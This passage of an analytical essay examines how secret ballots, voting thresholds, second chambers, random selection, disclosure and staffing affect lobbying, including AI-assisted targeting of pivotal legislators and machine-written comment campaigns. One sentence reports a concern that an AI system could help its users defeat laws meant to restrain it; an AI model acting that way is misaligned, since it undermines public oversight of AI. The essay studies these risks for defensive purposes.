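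Their accounts of particular bills show more clearly how secrecy might work. In 1985, when Congress began work on tax reform, lobbyists packed the committee rooms. The chairs closed the meetings, and the resulting 1986 law eliminated $60 billion a year in loopholes. In 2018 the Florida Senate approved a two-year ban on sales of AR-15-style rifles by voice vote, then rejected it when procedure required a roll call. The recorded vote probably changed some senators' choices, but gun groups, party leaders and the senators' own voters could all see it, so the case can't show whose reaction the senators feared.

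In *Congressional Transparency* (2019), her testimony to a House committee, the political scientist Frances Lee said that public scrutiny had moved serious bargaining into party leaders' offices, where the leaders choose who attends. Ordinary members lose influence, and the negotiators make less use of committees' expertise. This makes a few powerful people more valuable for lobbyists to reach.

Lee describes how Representatives Henry Waxman and Thomas Bliley negotiated a 1996 law on pesticides in food. Each trusted the other not to reveal his concessions if the talks failed, and both chambers passed the law unanimously. A leak from such talks would let groups attack one concession before anyone could see the whole deal. It would also show a targeter what each negotiator was willing to give up, which is hard to learn from votes.

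Recorded votes also encouraged members to propose amendments meant only to embarrass their opponents. House leaders responded by limiting amendments, including through closed rules, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Why A Well-Functioning Legislature Requires a Balance of Sunshine and Secrecy*. The brief comes from a research institute that D'Angelo founded, so it isn't independent support for his view. If the brief is right, making votes public strengthened the leaders' control of the agenda.

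### What voters lose

D'Angelo and Ranalli would close drafting sessions to the public and allow secret ballots in committees and on amendments, but keep final votes on the record. Voters could still see whether their representative supported a law, but not who had voted in committee to remove a safeguard from it. That is a serious loss, because McKay found lobbyists' wording in amendments that senators offered in committee. Secrecy there would protect members from lobbyists' threats, but also protect those who do lobbyists favours.

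Ordinary voters rely on open votes too. Legislators would have less reason to heed calls from constituents, like those in the Michigan experiment, if nobody could check their votes. D'Angelo and Ranalli reply that citizens rarely follow Congress. They cite a poll in which only 45% of Americans knew who Neil Gorsuch was two months after the Senate confirmed him to the Supreme Court. But voters don't have to follow every vote themselves, because journalists and rival candidates search the records for them.

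Privacy doesn't guarantee a deal either. Brookings' *Why Critics of Transparency Are Wrong* (2016) gives the example of the congressional "Super Committee" on the deficit, which worked in secret and still failed because its members disagreed about taxes.

Research on the states doesn't fully support either side. In *The Illusion of Accountability*, Kirkland and Harden studied laws that open legislative meetings to the public and found that they changed neither legislators' behaviour nor citizens' ability to influence it. The book's chapter "Compromise" (2022) finds virtually no effect on legislators' willingness to compromise, contrary to a common argument for secrecy. But legislatures with open meetings had more organised interest groups around them. These laws cover meetings, so the findings may not apply to secret ballots.

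Sanders and Schneier think public inspection could help defend against AI targeting by alerting voters that someone had corrupted a decision. They add that an attacker who can manipulate legislators might also manipulate public opinion.

### Higher thresholds

In the vote-buying example with nine indifferent members and an opponent who bids last with 10 to spend, the buyer's best strategy is to pay all nine. If the quota is q, the opponent must win back 10 − q of them, so the buyer has to pay each one 10/(10 − q).

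Now suppose someone who wants to block the bill bids first, and a supporter can then spend up to 10. The supporter must win over q members, so the blocker has to pay each of the nine members 10/q. The table shows both totals.

| Quota | Cheapest price of passing the bill | Members needed to block it | Cheapest price of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 4 | 15 |
| 7 | 30 | 3 | 12.9 |
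| 8 | 45 | 2 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Raising the quota from 5 to 7 raises the price of passage by two thirds. It also cuts the number of members a blocker needs from five to three and lowers the blocker's price by about 29%.

The 2025 Senate shows the same trade-off. Republican leaders needed only one of four holdouts under reconciliation, but would have needed seven Democrats for an ordinary bill. An outsider would have had to win over all seven to pass an ordinary bill, but could have focused on any one of them to block it.

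Sanders and Schneier warn that a legislature worried about AI manipulation may respond by making laws harder to pass, which favours people who like the status quo. They also worry that an AI system could help its users defeat laws meant to restrain it, which higher voting thresholds would make easier.

Higher voting thresholds do little against microlegislation. If a bill has 90 supporters in the Senate, a clause hidden in it passes whether the threshold is 51 or 60 votes.

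### A second chamber

About a third of countries have two legislative chambers, according to Testa's *Bicameralism*. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 chapter *The Bicameral Legislature* suggests that two chambers elected on different bases could have much the same effect as a three-fourths rule in a single chamber, possibly with less bargaining. They doubted, though, that theory alone could settle the comparison.

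Suppose the bill in the vote-buying example must pass two chambers of nine members, each by simple majority, and the opponent can spend its 10 in either one. The buyer must then spend 18 to protect each chamber, which doubles its total cost to 36, even though the opponent needs no more money than before.

*Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Diermeier and Myerson, 1999) uses a vote-buying model to explain why chambers adopt different internal rules. If one of the two chambers in the example raises its quota to seven, the buyer must pay that chamber's members 30 instead of 18. The higher price may drive some buyers away, but the other chamber bears part of that loss. Each chamber therefore has a reason to adopt a supermajority rule or to create internal veto players, such as committees that can block bills. A president's veto gives chambers a similar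 reason. In a legislature with only one chamber, the members would bear the whole loss, so they have more reason to delegate power to a leader who can make a deal.

If Diermeier and Myerson are right, a second chamber can lead to more committee chairs with the power to stop a bill, and each of them is a possible leverage point. That would weaken the case for a second chamber as protection against lobbying. Their model, however, assumes that legislators care only about payments.

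Testa reports that a second chamber still raises a lobby's costs when members also care about policy, as long as the median members of the two chambers have similar views. When the chambers are far apart politically, a second chamber can make capture easier. Comparisons of corruption across countries fit this pattern, since the benefit of a second chamber is smaller when the chambers are polarised. Countries with polarised chambers may differ in other ways that affect corruption, so this evidence is only suggestive.

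Deadlines can also make a second chamber help a lobby. *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (Facchini and Testa, 2016) models a lobby that wants lawmakers to pass an expensive version of a policy. Suppose lawmakers value the clean bill at 10, the expensive version at 6 and no bill at 0. In a single chamber, lawmakers who refuse the lobby can still pass the clean bill, so the lobby must offer them at least 4. With two chambers, the delay might leave only a 50% chance of passing the clean bill in time. Refusing is then worth 5, which is less than 6, so lawmakers accept the expensive version without payment.

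Nebraska is the clearest practical case. It voted in 1934 to replace its two chambers with one and is still the only US state to have done so. Critics feared that it would become a paradise for lobbyists, but Facchini and Testa report that this didn't happen and that Nebraska ranks among the least corrupt states. One state can't prove that single chambers are safer, but Nebraska's record is evidence against the claim that a second chamber is essential.

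A second chamber can also give a lobbyist a reason to win non-pivotal votes beyond the first chamber's quota. In a model Testa describes, members of the second chamber treat a large majority in the first as a sign that a bill is good, and reject bills that passed narrowly. Close scrutiny takes time and staff, and Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, find that second chambers are most likely to provide it in professionalised state legislatures.

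Sanders and Schneier point out that dividing power among institutions limits the damage an attacker can do through any one of them but gives the attacker more places to try. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing each of two chambers, independently, it has a 36% chance of passing both, so an opponent starts with a 64% chance of success. An advocate of microlegislation also gains, because a second chamber is another place to insert a clause.

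### Choosing decision-makers by lot

Lobbyists can spend years getting to know the members of a permanent committee, but much of that effort is wasted if a clerk instead draws the members at random shortly before the decision. Suppose a lobbyist has lasting influence over 30 of a chamber's 100 members. If five of them sit on a permanent committee of nine, the lobbyist controls it. If the clerk draws nine members at random on the morning of the vote, the chance that the lobbyist influences at least five is about 9%. The lobbyist would need influence over 50 members to have an even chance.

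Random selection gives less protection when the lobbyist can try repeatedly. If the chamber draws a new committee for each of ten similar bills, the lobbyist with 30 members has about a 60% chance of controlling at least one committee.

The French Third Republic used a partial lottery to choose its budget committee from the 1870s until 1910. Cirone and Van Coppenolle's *Bridging the Gap* describes how the lower house each year divided its roughly 580 members by lot into 11 groups. Within hours, each group chose three of its members for the committee. An influential faction couldn't know in advance which of its members would be in the same group, so it had little chance to arrange who was chosen.

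Cirone and Van Coppenolle found that landowners and factory owners held between 10% and 30% of house seats but on average less than 10% of committee seats. Younger, middle-class and centrist members were over-represented on the committee. In 1910 the house voted 300 to 196 against keeping the lottery and let parties fill the committee seats. The wealthy elite then became more likely to win places, and members who had switched parties became less likely to.

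This is reasonable evidence that a lottery can weaken cliques, but Cirone and Van Coppenolle could compare only one term before the change with one term after it. They measured who joined the committee but not lobbying or bribery. The committee's 33 members then served for a year, which left plenty of time to approach them.

A lottery is also hard to keep once parties are strong. Cirone and Van Coppenolle found that members of more cohesive French parties were more likely to vote to abolish it. In the German Empire, parties soon began to influence choices within the randomly drawn groups, and they abolished the system by 1893. The Dutch parliament, where national parties were slower to organise, kept its drawn groups until well into the twentieth century.

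Citizens' assemblies take random selection further by drawing members from the public. These members have no seats to defend and no voting records, so a targeter can learn little about them beforehand. Mehr Demokratie's *France draws lots again* describes two new French assemblies, one of 150 citizens in Paris and one in Lille that mixes elected politicians with randomly drawn participants. A lobbyist could prepare to approach the politicians in Lille long before the draw.

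Citizens drawn by lot may be easier to influence once they meet. They have no staff to check what they hear, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI models can change ordinary people's political views in conversation. The organisers also control the agenda by choosing the experts and questions. Most citizens' assemblies can only advise, so an elected body may still have the deciding vote. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* concludes that random selection is most useful for choosing citizens to act as impartial guardians of a democratic system. For instance, a randomly drawn panel could decide whether a stalled bill deserves a floor vote, which would weaken the chair who is blocking it.

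Some computer networks keep the draw secret. On the Algorand payment network, each participant's computer runs a private lottery using a secret key. The winners publish their decision with a proof that they won, so attackers can identify them only after they have acted.

The comparison with legislatures has limits. A network can draw from thousands of participants, while a legislature has a few hundred publicly known members. The network's computers check whether a message follows fixed rules, but legislators need time to study and debate a bill, and voters expect to know who made the decision. A winner could also privately tell a buyer about the draw. A network like Algorand works only if honest participants hold most of its money, and a legislature would need a similar majority of members who refuse bribes.

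AI may also weaken the protection that a late draw offers. A human lobbyist couldn't prepare for every possible committee, but a program could write a profile and a draft approach for all 435 representatives in advance, then use only the nine it needs. It couldn't build personal relationships with all of them this way.

Sanders and Schneier suggest testing such rules before adopting them. A defensive AI system would simulate attacks on different versions of a legislature, and designers would choose the least vulnerable version. The simulations would require the attacker's algorithm or something similar. Their results could also be misleading, since simulated legislators have so far been easier to sway than real ones. The table lists the main kind of influence that each rule weakens and the main kind it helps.

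| Rule | Influence it weakens | Influence it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Paying or threatening members according to how they vote | Paying opponents to stay away, and favours that voters can't trace |
| Higher quota | Buying a new law | Blocking a law by winning over a few members |
| Second chamber | Passing a bill through one captured chamber | Blocking a bill in either chamber, or adding a clause near a deadline |
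| Random selection | Cultivating members years in advance | Repeated attempts until a favourable group comes up |
| Late selection | Slow, personal lobbying | Prepared arguments that members have no time to check |

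## Do slower bills, disclosure and better-staffed legislatures help?

A company that uses AI to find the member who can decide a vote still has to win that member over, usually through human lobbyists and often with donations. In their essay on microlegislation at Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier therefore argue that existing safeguards against hidden influence will also work against lobbyists who use AI. They propose four main changes:

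- Legislatures should pass fewer omnibus bills, which combine many subjects and have to pass by a deadline.
- They should allow more time between amending a bill and voting on it, and invite public review in the meantime.
- Lobbyists should publish, within a few days, what they asked legislators for and why they think it serves the general interest.
- Governments should limit how former officials sell access to old colleagues, and keep enforcing those limits.

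These proposals don't rely on software that detects AI-written text, because human lobbyists will revise what a program produces and the final text won't reveal its use. The Belfer Center's *We Don't Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI* adds that such software has limited accuracy and would exclude constituents who use AI to write or translate. It argues that if a letter expresses what a real person thinks, it shouldn't matter whether a machine or an assistant helped.

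### Bills too big to stop

Sanders and Schneier object to omnibus bills mainly because legislators who find a bad clause can do little about it when the whole bill has to pass, and less because legislators lack time to read the bills.

The law that ended the 2025 government shutdown shows how time pressure can get a clause passed despite objections. The Senate added a clause letting senators sue for at least $500,000 if investigators had obtained their phone records without telling them. House members of both parties objected, but amending the bill would have sent it back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown. The House passed it unchanged, then voted 426 to 0 a week later to repeal the clause.

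More than 40 state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, which could keep out a hidden clause on an unrelated subject. The law professor Michael Gilbert distinguishes riders, which lack majority support and pass by being attached to a popular bill, from logrolls, in which members trade support so that each gets something. A strict single-subject rule blocks both, so it would stop many hidden clauses but also some of the concessions leaders use to build a majority.

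Courts also have to decide what counts as one subject. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen reported in 2010 that, in challenges to ballot measures, judges' politics mattered most where courts enforced the single-subject rule aggressively. In those states, judges upheld 83% of the measures whose policies they were likely to favour and 42% of those they were likely to oppose. Their evidence concerns measures that citizens put on the ballot, but judges face the same difficulty with legislation.

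A clause can also serve a narrow interest while staying on the bill's subject. Microsoft's lobbyists were behind the 2013 Massachusetts bill on schoolchildren's data, which would have satisfied a single-subject rule.

### Time between the last amendment and the vote

If 20 outsiders check a bill and each has a 2% chance per day of noticing a particular hidden clause, the chance that at least one notices it is 33% after one day and 70% after three.

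California voters amended the state constitution in 2016 to require that a bill's final text be online for 72 hours before a chamber passes it. New York requires three days, but the governor can waive the wait by declaring an immediate vote necessary. The US House has a 72-hour rule that the majority can waive when it sets the terms of debate. A waiting period that leaders can waive gives the least protection on urgent bills, the ones Sanders and Schneier worry about.

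Giving legislators more time to read a bill may also not be enough. The House's first version of the 2025 tax and spending bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. A committee published that clause more than a week before the vote, and newspapers reported it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill, then said in June that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no. The bill had passed by a single vote, so hers was decisive. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

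This case is better evidence for public scrutiny than for waiting. Greene had time to learn about the clause, but nobody told her about it. By the time the Senate considered the clause, it had drawn publicity, and senators had a chance to vote on it separately.

In their Belfer Center essay, Sanders and Schneier warn that a longer legislative process could favour the status quo, which is in tension with their call for more time before votes. A fixed wait of three days after the last amendment is a small delay for most bills, but when a bill has a one-vote majority, it gives opponents three more days to change one supporter's vote.

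### What disclosure reveals

US federal lobbyists report every quarter which issues and bills they worked on and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. They don't have to name the members they contacted, so a reader can't tell whether a company approached 200 members or only one committee chair.

Some other systems provide more detail:

| Place | What the public can see | When |
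|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Issues, bills, and the chamber or agency contacted | Within 20 days of the end of each quarter |
| Canada | The senior official or legislator contacted, the date and the subject | By the 15th of the next month |
| Ireland | The official or legislator contacted and the result the lobbyist wanted | Within 21 days of the end of each four-month period |
| European Commission | Meetings that commissioners and managers hold with lobbyists | Within two weeks |

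Ireland's rules come closest to what Sanders and Schneier want, but a lobbying report can still arrive after the vote. Some American states are much slower. Sanders and Schneier note that North Dakota requires reports only once a year, and that nine states don't require lobbyists to report their pay. Georgia's legislature voted in 2025 to replace twice-monthly reports during its session with monthly ones (State and Federal Communications, 2025). With reports due on the fifth of each month, March's lobbying would have been disclosed on April 5, a day after that year's session ended.

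Late disclosure also hides who pays for a campaign. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron funded a group fighting rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. By the time her report appeared in October, regulators had recommended delaying the rules and the group had claimed victory.

Much influence work never appears in lobbying reports. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) puts federal lobbying revenue in the first year of President Trump's second term above $5 billion. That total largely leaves out strategic advice from former lawmakers, paid grassroots campaigns, polling and public relations. Vote forecasts would probably go unreported too, because a company can buy one without contacting any officials.

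States can define lobbying more broadly. Hawaii's definition includes campaigns that ask people to contact their legislators, according to the Hawaii State Ethics Commission's *Lobbyist Registration & Expenditure Reporting* (2026). California's Fair Political Practices Commission advised that organisations employing lobbyists must report payments for influence work even when the recipient isn't a lobbyist.

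The EU Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that lobby the EU's institutions. No law forces an organisation to join, but commissioners and senior officials may meet only registered lobbyists. Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings with lobbyists. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that the register gave useful but limited information, partly because its rules left out unplanned meetings, phone calls and emails. The Commission extended its rules on publishing meetings to about 1,500 managers in 2025, but a lobbyist can still make a request by phone without leaving a public record.

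Disclosure systems help researchers and journalists find out who met whom. It is harder to tell whether they reduce what lobbyists win, because governments often tighten disclosure after a scandal, and the scandal itself may make officials more careful.

### Limits on money and on former officials

Contribution limits cap what a lobbyist can pay for a vote. In the earlier example from Snyder's model, the lobbyist has to pay the median member 15 to move policy from 40 to 90. If the law allows at most 10 per member, the lobbyist can't buy the median member's vote for 90 but can still buy it for a more moderate proposal, up to about 83, where the price reaches 10.

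Some of the best evidence that such limits matter comes from Colombia. Its campaign limits change at certain population thresholds, so Saad Gulzar, Miguel Rueda and Nelson Ruiz could compare otherwise similar towns. They reported in 2022 that looser limits led to more and larger public contracts for the winning mayoral candidate's donors. A mayor acting alone can do more for a donor than most legislators can, so the result applies best to legislators with similar control over a decision, such as committee chairs.

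Donation limits do less when a small donation is enough to gain influence. Stratmann estimated that farm groups won votes with an extra $180 per member, far below the $5,000 that a US political action committee may give a candidate for each election. If donations mainly buy meetings, a donor can stay under the limit and still get one. Federal law also doesn't limit independent spending on campaigns.

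Gift limits cover the small favours that may help a lobbyist get a hearing. In the experiment by Grose and co-authors, lobbyists gained support by taking a legislator's aide to dinner, so a gift rule would affect that tactic only if it covered staff. Mondaq's *New Year, New Developments in State Campaign Finance, Ethics and Lobbying* reports that Rhode Island doubled its limit to $50 per gift and $150 a year but extended the rule to gifts from lobbyists and their employers.

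Limits on lobbying by former officials target access, which Sanders and Schneier say their imagined AI lobbyist couldn't supply. Former US senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving, and former representatives for one. Michigan's Public Act 75 sets a two-year ban on paid lobbying by former governors, lieutenant governors and department heads whose terms begin in 2027 or later, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). Public Act 76 bars sitting legislators from taking pay to lobby other governments.

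These bans usually cover contacting officials but not advising a client on whom to contact. A former senator could therefore spend a two-year ban correcting a program's guesses about which former colleagues are open to persuasion, while a registered lobbyist makes the visits.

### Staff who can check a lobbyist's claims

Legislators with few staff rely more on outsiders for facts and bill text. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared state laws with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of businesses and mostly conservative legislators, and found that states whose legislators had less time and staff were more likely to use the council's bills. Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray found in 2019 that less professional legislatures also copied more text from other states' laws.

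Neither result proves that hiring staff would reduce lobbyists' influence, because well-staffed legislatures tend to be in large states, which differ in many other ways. California has one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, but organised groups still openly sponsor many of its bills. Zelizer's first experiment with a staffer's research is better evidence that legislators use independent information when they get it.

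Staff also determine whether a public body can cope with machine-written messages. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator who represents several cities with fewer than 10,000 people, said at a hearing published by CalMatters that a city couldn't process 20,000 to 50,000 comments that arrived two days before a meeting. He said its council would have to ignore them all or guess which ones mattered.

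More staff would also create more people to lobby. An aide who writes the summary that a pivotal member relies on becomes worth lobbying. Nonpartisan staff who work for the whole legislature and stay for many years are probably harder to influence than a member's own aides, who may want a lobbying job later.

### Who gains from open data

Published records of votes, donations and meetings help the public look for undue influence, but they also provide data for AI targeting. Canada's lobbying reports, for example, could supply the links between lobbyists and legislators that Sanders and Schneier's graph design needs. Sanders and Schneier still oppose hiding such records because they see the move toward publishing them as a gain for democracy.

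Hiding the records would probably hurt the public more than professional lobbyists. A large lobbying firm can replace some of the lost information by talking to members, aides and whips, which a local newspaper can't easily do. The strongest exception is an outsider without contacts, such as a foreign government, which depends more on public records.

Slow disclosure gives a targeter training data while leaving the public little chance to act. A program can learn how members respond to donations from records that are a year old, but a voter who wants to stop an amendment needs to know about the donation before the vote. North Dakota's annual reports are an extreme case of slow disclosure.

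Disclosure helps the public more when the records are published promptly, are easy to connect with particular bills, and cover a subject that people already follow, such as abortion or taxes. A journalist can then report a link between a donor and a clause, and members may fear the publicity. On an obscure subject, such as a technical clause about insurance, only the company that stands to profit may have a reason to study the data, so the same database can mostly help lobbyists.

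### Rules on AI since 2025

Few rules deal directly with AI in lobbying. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* judged it unlikely that Congress or the Trump administration would restrict AI in politics. State laws have mostly concerned election advertising, such as a 2026 Tennessee bill on disclaimers described by State and Federal Communications (2026). The main rules that affect contact with officials are these:

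| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1159 | Governor signed it on September 30, 2026 | Using AI to fake a person's contact with a government agency |
| California AB 1736 | Governor signed it on July 13, 2026 | Fake public support created by organisations that employ lobbyists |
| US H.R. 9643 | House committee approved it on July 22, 2026 | Computer-generated comments on federal regulations |
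| EU political advertising regulation | Fully applicable since October 10, 2025 | Paid messages meant to influence elections or legislation |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 | Systems meant to influence elections or referendums |

None of these stops a lobbyist from using a forecast to choose which legislators to approach.

SB 1159 provides that AI systems are not "persons" under California's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own comments and requests if the volume is consistent with ordinary participation, according to the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The bill also bans "knowingly" faking a person's contact with a "governmental agency". The ban doesn't define that term, so it may not cover a faked letter to a legislator.

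In its analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection questioned how much the bill would change, since no California agency was treating AI systems as people. Two civil liberties groups objected that officials couldn't tell who had used AI without questioning members of the public. The law lets agencies use verification tools that AI companies provide, but the analysis describes these as covering audio, images and video, so they might expose a fake speaker on a video call but not a fake letter.

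Proving that a letter is fake is also difficult. Southern California's air-quality agency contacted a sample of the supposed senders of the CiviClick comments, but only five replied, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were false. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the Bay Area, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which supported the air-quality rules.

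AB 1736 is better suited to regulating contact with legislators. California already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or sending officials messages in other people's names without consent. AB 1736 extends this ban to the organisations that employ them (Nakano 2026, *Legislative Update*). The law applies whether or not AI is used, as Sanders and Schneier recommend.

The federal bill covers agencies, not Congress. The office of its sponsor, Rep. Clay Higgins, says it would require agencies to verify that comments come from humans. The House passed an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but the committee vote on the current version was 24 to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The bill isn't meant to discourage mass comments, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026).

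The EU's advertising regulation is broader than most American rules because it includes messages designed to influence a law. A company that buys online advertisements to turn a pivotal member's voters against a bill must identify itself as the sponsor, and the regulation restricts its use of personal data to target those voters. The regulation does not cover a private meeting with the member. The AI Act's high-risk category covers systems meant to sway voters in elections and referendums, but not systems meant to sway members voting in a parliament.

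Canada has relied on an existing rule. *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the country's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, said lobbyists who use AI must still act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead officials. The rule would cover false claims that a lobbyist copied from a chatbot without checking, but not accurate arguments that a program wrote for a carefully chosen member.

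### Running the calculations in defence

Regulators have begun to use AI on political records. The compliance firm MultiState reports that Montana's system flags campaign finance filings for officials to review, and that the state hopes to have a similar tool for lobbying in its 2027 session. Hawaii uses AI in investigations. Each state restricts its system to its own rules and has people check the results. Complaints that outsiders prepared with AI were less useful to regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut, because the programs often applied another state's requirements.

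A legislature could also compare amendments with donors' interests. Suppose a committee considers 564 amendments, the number in McKay's study, and 20 of them are hidden favours to donors. A program that catches 90% of the favours and wrongly flags 10% of the other amendments would flag 18 favours and about 54 others. If officials published the list unchecked, about three out of four accusations would be wrong. Members often receive money from industries that employ their constituents, so a match between a donor and an amendment is weak evidence by itself.

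Text matching is more reliable when lobbyists reuse wording. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model legislation and found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from it over eight years. Lobbyists can now evade this method more easily by asking a language model to reword each copy.

A program could instead identify who benefits. Le and colleagues instruct a language model to take the role of each affected party, decide whether a bill matters to that party, and mark the effect as a benefit or a harm. The model can then revise its answer after seeing the other parties' answers. A legislature could run every late amendment through such a program and look for clauses that help only one company. The answers don't include the size of the benefit, though, so they wouldn't distinguish a trivial advantage from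 a billion-dollar one.

A lobbyist could use the same program to test drafts. If it catches 90% of hidden clauses and a drafting system writes 100 versions, about ten will go undetected, and the lobbyist can submit the most profitable. Keeping the program private would make this harder, but would also prevent outsiders from checking whether officials use it fairly. Sanders and Schneier add that monitoring for unusual spending around an amendment might detect the problem only after the damage is done.

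An ethics office could also calculate which members are most likely to be pivotal on a bill and review their reported meetings first. For the ferry bill, it would look at Rask and Adeyemi before Finch. In the close House vote from the earlier forecasting example, each member had only about a 6% chance of being pivotal, so the office would have little reason to check one member before another. Party leaders who obtained the rankings could use them to pressure undecided members.

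The office can identify some leverage points without a forecast because the rules give committee chairs, conference negotiators and Rules Committee members power over many bills. A legislature could require faster reports of lobbyists' contacts with them. Outsiders already know who holds these positions, so the requirement wouldn't reveal new targets, but the reports would show lobbyists which competitors had gained access.
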